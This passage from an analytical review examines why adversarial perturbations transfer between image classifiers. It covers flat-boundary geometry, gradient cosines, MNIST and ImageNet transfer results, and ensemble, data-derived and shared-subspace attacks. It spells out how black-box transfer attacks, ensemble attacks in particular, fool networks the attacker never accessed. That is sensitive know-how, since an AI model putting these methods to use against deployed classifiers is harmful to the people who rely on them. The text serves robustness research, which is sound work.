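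Curvature also removes the upper limit on the number of shared directions. The limit assumes flat boundaries, which confine every perturbation that fools both models to one cone around u + v. Two networks with curved boundaries like those Paiton and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 could share many more directions than the formula allows, or fewer if their boundaries bend in different places. Charles and colleagues draw an example with two curved boundaries, where a direction that fools one classifier at one point doesn't fool it at other points with the same label, and doesn't fool the other classifier at any such point.

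Multiple wrong labels have a similar effect. A perturbation transfers even if the two models give different wrong answers, so each model's adversarial region is a union of regions, one per wrong label. This union is usually not convex, so the theorem of Amelunxen and colleagues doesn't apply to it directly. But if each wrong label has a flat boundary, the theorem applies to each label's cone separately, and the models share an adversarial direction if a cone from one intersects a cone from the other.

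## Tests of whether models share these directions

A clean test of the 2017 claim would use pairs of models that are equally similar but have different numbers of adversarial directions. If the claim is right, perturbations should transfer more often within the pairs that have more directions. The 2017 paper allows a rougher comparison, between two pairs of MNIST networks that also differ in other ways. Other experiments change or measure how similar the models are, without counting directions.

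### The two MNIST pairs as a test

The results of Tramèr and colleagues are consistent with the expected pattern. The fully connected source has more directions than the convolutional one (44 against 15), and a larger share of them transfers (56% against 15%). A single gradient step also transfers more often from the fully connected source (94% against 69%).

With only two pairs of networks, though, any other difference between the pairs could be the cause. The two fully connected networks differ only in depth. The convolutional source has three convolutional layers with filters 5 to 8 pixels wide, while its target has two convolutional layers with 5-pixel filters, followed by a fully connected layer. The fully connected networks may have learned more similar decision boundaries than the convolutional ones did.

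Both explanations fit the flat-boundary model. If the two boundaries are equally distant, a full gradient step transfers when the gradient cosine is at least 1/√N, where N is the source's count. This threshold is 0.15 for a count of 44 and 0.26 for a count of 15. If the cosine were 0.2 in both pairs, the step would transfer in the fully connected pair but not in the convolutional pair, because their counts differ. But if both sources had a count of 15, cosines of 0.4 in the fully connected pair and 0.2 in the convolutional pair would produce the same outcome through similarity alone. The paper reports no gradient cosines, so we can't tell which explanation is correct.

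Comparing images would provide far more data than comparing two pairs. Counts for the fully connected source range up to more than 200, so one could test whether perturbations of high-count images transfer more often between the same two networks. However, high-count images are also nearer the boundary, which itself helps transfer. Scaling each image's budget to its boundary distance would remove that advantage, but with a flat boundary it would also make every count the same. Only the number of directions that come from curvature or extra boundaries would still vary, and a greedy search counts those. A useful experiment would therefore match images on boundary distance and gradient cosine, then test whether perturbations transfer better for images where the greedy search finds more directions.

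Tramèr and colleagues also have evidence that their models resemble each other in general. They compared a logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM, another simple classifier) and a neural network. When they moved digits towards the nearest digit of another class, the logistic regression's label changed after a distance of about 4, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 away from that point. The direction towards another digit isn't adversarial, so this closeness doesn't depend on how many adversarial directions there are. The SVM was an exception, because the gaps to the other models were much larger along adversarial directions computed on it. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the SVM being trained to separate each digit from all the rest.

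### Nearly perpendicular gradients on ImageNet

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured the cosine between different networks' gradients, which the MNIST study did not report. They used five ImageNet networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 images that all five classified correctly. The average cosine for each pair of networks was between 0.01 and 0.04. The ResNets' gradients were slightly closer to one another than to those of the other two networks.

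Yet perturbations transferred well. Liu and colleagues measured a perturbation's size as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on the 0–255 scale. Their accuracy figures imply these results on networks that the attacker did not use:

| Perturbation | Size | Images misclassified by the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, one source | about 23.5 | 75–93% |
| Many steps, one source | about 23 | 61–95% |
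| Many steps, one source, small | 1.2–1.6 | 0–16% |
| Random noise | about 23.6 | 14–33% |
| One gradient step, four sources | about 17 | 77–81% |
| Many steps, four sources | about 17 | 94–100% |

Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed that aligned gradients explain transfer. Liu and colleagues describe the gradients as orthogonal and seem too quick to rule out this explanation for ImageNet. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, positive or negative. Averaged over 100 images, chance alone would give roughly 0.0003. The measured averages are at least 30 times larger, so the networks' gradients do have something in common.

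A small cosine can also be enough for transfer when the perturbation is large. A perturbation of size 23.5 per pixel value has an ℓ2 norm of about 9,100. With a cosine of 0.02, a step of that length along the source gradient moves the image about 180 towards the target's boundary. The CaffeNet results implied a typical boundary distance of about 50, so even a cosine of 0.01 would move a typical image across it, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ. The small perturbations in the third row have an ℓ2 norm of about 500 and, with a cosine of 0.02, would move the image only about 10 towards the boundary. They rarely transfer, as the flat-boundary model predicts.

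With a budget of 9,100 and a boundary distance of 50, each network would also have about 33,000 orthogonal adversarial perturbations under that model. This high count doesn't independently support the claim about dimension, because the same ratio of budget to distance also explains the transfer. The perturbations are also clearly visible. They change brightness by an average of 23 levels, more than the usual maximum of 16, and random noise of the same size already causes quite a few errors.

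Liu and colleagues took one photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the label each network gave it across the plane containing VGG-16's gradient and a random perpendicular direction. The five networks' boundaries nearly coincided in this plane. Moving the image against the gradient also changed the label, and over a shorter distance than moving it in the random direction. This would not happen if the loss were linear, so the loss's curvature put a boundary on both sides of the image. VGG-16 also had a small pocket of wrong labels inside the region that the other networks labelled correctly. A perturbation that ends in this pocket fools only VGG-16, which may be one reason why small perturbations seldom transfer. These results come from a single image, so how common they are is unknown.

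When two networks misclassified the same perturbed image, they usually assigned it different wrong labels. Among images that a VGG-16 gradient step made both networks misclassify, the two labels matched in 13% to 35% of cases, which is far more than chance would produce with 1,000 labels.

### Perturbations computed on several models

Two models with flat decision boundaries share many more adversarial directions than an attack on one of them reveals, because the best shared perturbation lies between their gradients. Liu and colleagues used a practical version of this idea, shown in the four-source rows of the table. They averaged the class probabilities of four networks, computed perturbations against the average and tested them on a fifth network. The many-step version of this attack fooled the fifth network on 94% to 100% of images, with smaller perturbations than the single-source attacks.

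The improvement was more striking when the attacker was aiming for a particular wrong label. Perturbations computed from a single source network produced that label on another network for at most 4% of images, and making them larger barely helped. Perturbations of size about 30 computed from four source networks produced it on the fifth for 11% to 46% of images. Perturbations that push several networks to the same label evidently existed, but a single network's gradients were of little help in finding them.

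The one-step version fits the theory less well. If four gradients are perpendicular and equally long, their sum has a cosine of 0.5 with each. (Liu and colleagues suggest that the combined gradient would be nearly perpendicular to each one, but this holds only for a network that contributes little to the sum.) If a fifth network's gradient has a cosine of 0.02 with each of the four, its cosine with the sum is about 0.04. Doubling the cosine should more than make up for the smaller step, but the one-step attack on four networks did about as well as one on a single network, and perhaps slightly worse. The flat-boundary model doesn't explain why many steps and several sources work so well together. Taking many steps lets an attacker adjust the perturbation's direction where the boundaries bend, and a perturbation that has to fool four networks is presumably less likely to rely on the peculiarities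 of one.

### A direction computed from the data alone

If models share adversarial directions because they learn from similar data, it should be possible to find such a direction without using any model. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on the task of telling 3s from 7s. They averaged all the 3s, averaged all the 7s, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction. They then moved every image a distance of 4 along it, towards the opposite class:

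| Classifier | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Shifting images along the difference between the classes' average images fooled all four classifiers to some extent. The proposed explanation treats each classifier as a linear one applied to a set of features, which may be the pixels themselves, products of pixels or the values in a network's last hidden layer. Accurate classifiers for this task had weights that pointed roughly along the difference between the classes' average features. If shifting the pixels also moves the features along that difference, the shift lowers the classifier's score for the correct class. The shift moved the features this way for every classifier in the table except the convolutional network,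 which was also the least affected by it.

In a version covering all ten digits, shifting images by at most 0.3 per pixel, using the differences between class averages, cut accuracy to 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional one. The differences between ten class averages span at most nine dimensions, so a small set of directions is enough to cause many errors on every model. However, the shift partly changes the image into another digit. Some shifted images contain a faint "ghost" of that digit, although their correct labels remain obvious.

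### When both models are vulnerable but share little

In the counterexample with two altered central pixels, models can be accurate without using the difference between class averages. The product of the two pixel values is negative in every 3 and positive in every 7, so its sign separates the classes perfectly. If each pixel is positive as often as negative in both classes, neither value alone helps a linear classifier distinguish the classes.

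After retraining on the altered images, ordinary gradient perturbations still fooled the linear classifier but not the quadratic one. Changing the sign pattern of the central pixels fooled the quadratic classifier but not the linear one. (Tramèr and colleagues describe this as flipping the sign of the two pixels. Flipping both would leave the product unchanged, so the attack must change one of them.)

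Tramèr and colleagues did not count either classifier's adversarial directions, but their explanation suggests why a higher count might not have helped. They also describe a thought experiment in which two models learn from separate sets of features. If one network took only the top half of each digit as input and the other only the bottom half, each could have 25 orthogonal adversarial perturbations within its own half, and none would change the other's input. An attacker would need to combine perturbations of both halves to fool both networks. Tramèr and colleagues expected that perturbations computed on a third model, trained on all the features, would still do so.

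The 3s and 7s contain artificial pixels, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real data set has a similar property. The example shows that two accurate but vulnerable models need not be vulnerable to each other's perturbations. More directions could still make transfer more likely among models that learn similar features.

### Changing the similarity while the dimension stays fixed

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) controlled similarity more directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the later version of the 2025 work on overlapping features. They trained small linear networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. The hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, so the directions that represented different classes overlapped.

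Because of this overlap, evidence for one class also changes the scores of others. The perturbation that best moves an input from class j to class k changes each input value in proportion to

v·(w_k − w_j),

where v is the hidden direction to which the network maps that input value, and w_k and w_j are the directions it uses to read out the two classes. Many-step attacks found almost exactly this perturbation, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97.

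Stevinson and colleagues then varied which classes tended to have evidence at the same time. In one condition the inputs were independent, in another the classes came in pairs, and in the third neighbouring classes around a circle tended to occur together. They trained ten networks per condition from different random starting points and compared all 45 pairs of networks. For networks with six classes and two hidden dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' arrangements was 0.18 with independent inputs, 0.47 with paired classes and 0.92 with the circle. The transfer rates for these conditions, given above, were 5%, 33% and 98%.

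Transfer went from rare to almost certain across the three conditions, although the networks had the same number of hidden dimensions in each. Because the networks were linear, that number also limits how many independent input directions can affect the output. Stevinson and colleagues did not count orthogonal perturbations around each input, and those counts may have changed if the data moved the decision boundaries. Another experiment could hold the correlations fixed and measure transfer at several hidden-layer widths.

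Stevinson and colleagues also describe two models with three classes and two hidden dimensions. In both models, the hidden directions for classes 1 and 2 are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The direction for class 3 is (1, 1)/√2 in the first model and (1, −1)/√2 in the second. By the formula above, the best perturbation from class 1 to class 2 is proportional to (−1, 1, 0) in the first model and (−1, 1, −1.41) in the second. They conclude that two models can use the same subspace and still have different attacks. However, the models share a subspace only in the hidden layer. In the input space, each model responds to changes within a plane, and the two planes meet at 60 degrees, so they share only a line.

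The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, with a narrow layer just before the output. They tested whether the overlap between classes in this layer predicts how an attack changes the scores of classes other than the image's original class and the attack's target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network classified only 59% of unaltered images correctly. The arrangement of classes in the layer was similar across training runs, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, but the experiments didn't measure how often a perturbation transfers between models.

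The agreement between runs disappeared when each run adapted a transformer already trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10. Accuracy was nearly 100%, the classes were about equally far apart, and which pairs were closer varied at random between runs. If the arrangement of classes is the main cause of transfer, perturbations should transfer less well between these networks. A test of this could be hard to interpret, because networks adapted from the same starting point share many other features.

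### Perturbing pixels and hidden layers

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* examines attacks that alter a network's internal values instead of the image. Its mathematical argument uses two networks. The first converts an image x into a list of hidden values φ(x) and outputs w·φ(x). The second rotates the hidden values and rotates its weights to match, so both networks give the same output for every image. Any perturbation of the pixels therefore has the same effect on both.

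A perturbation δ added to the hidden values generally doesn't transfer between two networks whose hidden values differ by a rotation Q. It changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ, where w is the first network's output weight vector. If δ points along w, the best direction for attacking the first network, the change in the second network's output equals the change in the first's multiplied by the cosine between w and Qw. For a random rotation and H hidden values, that cosine typically has a magnitude of about 1/√H, or 0.04 for 512 values. Half the time it is negative, so the attack moves the second network's output in the opposite direction from the one intended.

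In this example, both networks have the same number of orthogonal adversarial perturbations in the hidden layer at any budget, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles. But the first network's best perturbation has almost no effect on the second, so two networks can match in dimension without having similar adversarial directions.

The accompanying experiment used ten ResNet18 networks that were trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy and differed only in their random starting points. The researchers computed their universal perturbations on one to seven of these networks and added them either to the pixels or to the values at one of four layers, with ℓ∞ budgets between 0.25 and 1. The paper gives the success rates only as graphs. Pixel perturbations succeeded on new networks about as often as on the networks used to compute them, or slightly less often. Hidden-layer perturbations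 did much worse on new networks, though some at the first layer occasionally transferred.

The failure in hidden layers is weak evidence about whether the networks share directions in pixel space, because hidden unit 7 in one network has no particular relation to unit 7 in another, even if both have learned the same features. The pixel result is more relevant, but it comes from networks with identical designs and training data. The allowed perturbations may also be very large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.25 lets each pixel change by 64 brightness levels.

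Adding source networks made no apparent difference here, though it helped greatly in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The pixel perturbations already transferred almost as well as they worked on their source networks, so transfer had little room to improve.

### Training models to have different gradients

Another way to test the role of similarity is to train networks whose gradients point in different directions. The flat-boundary calculation for two models extends to a group. Suppose n models each have N orthogonal adversarial perturbations, their boundaries are equally distant, and every pair has the gradient cosine c. The largest set that fools all of them has about

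N(1 + (n − 1)c)/n

members. For five networks with N = 25, perpendicular gradients leave five shared perturbations. If every pair has a cosine of −0.25, the five gradients add up to zero, and no perturbation raises all five losses to first order. Five gradients can't be more opposed than that on average.

The 2019 diversity training, which separated the gradients of CIFAR-10 networks within a group, helped against transferred attacks mainly at the smallest perturbation budget. This would be expected if a larger budget makes up for poor alignment. However, the attacks were created on a separately trained group, so the experiment did not measure transfer between the networks whose gradients had been separated. An attack could also succeed by changing the group's joint prediction without changing every member's.

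Stevinson and colleagues cite work by Christopher Wiedeman and Ge Wang in which decorrelating the features of different networks reduced transfer. Such results support feature similarity as a cause of transfer. To draw conclusions about dimension, an experimenter would also have to check that this training left each network's number of adversarial directions and boundary distance unchanged.

### Searching only a small shared subspace

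Some attacks try to improve transfer by searching only a small subspace that several models share. This is consistent with the claim that a larger shared space makes transfer more likely, because restricting the search changes which perturbations the attacker finds without changing how many exist.

To see why a restriction can help, suppose two gradients each have length 1 and a component of length 0.2 inside a shared subspace. The rest of each gradient is specific to its own model and perpendicular to the whole of the other gradient. If the cosine between the components inside the subspace is 0.5, the cosine between the full gradients is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.02, which is about the value Liu and colleagues measured.

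If an attacker keeps only the part of the source gradient that lies in the shared subspace and rescales it to the full budget, the resulting direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's gradient. It moves the image five times as far towards the target's boundary as the full source gradient does with the same budget. The attack on the source is weaker, because the cosine with the source's gradient drops from 1 to 0.2. At a budget of ten times the boundary distance, the restricted perturbation reaches both boundaries, while the full source gradient gets only a fifth of the way to the target's.

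The two models have the same adversarial cones before and after the restriction. At that budget, each has 100 orthogonal adversarial perturbations, and by the two-gradient formula they share 51. The attacker needs only one shared perturbation, and a small subspace can be a good place to search for it. A random subspace of the same size would not help, because it would discard the common part of the gradients along with the rest.

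An attacker also needs more than the source's gradient at a single image to find the subspace, because that gradient doesn't show which part is shared. The attacker could compare several models, as in the four-source attacks, or combine many images, as Liu and Canu did to learn a space that they report works across models. Success would show that the models have useful directions in common. Testing the claim about dimension would require comparing pairs of models whose shared spaces differ in size, using the same attack and the same budget relative to the boundary distance.
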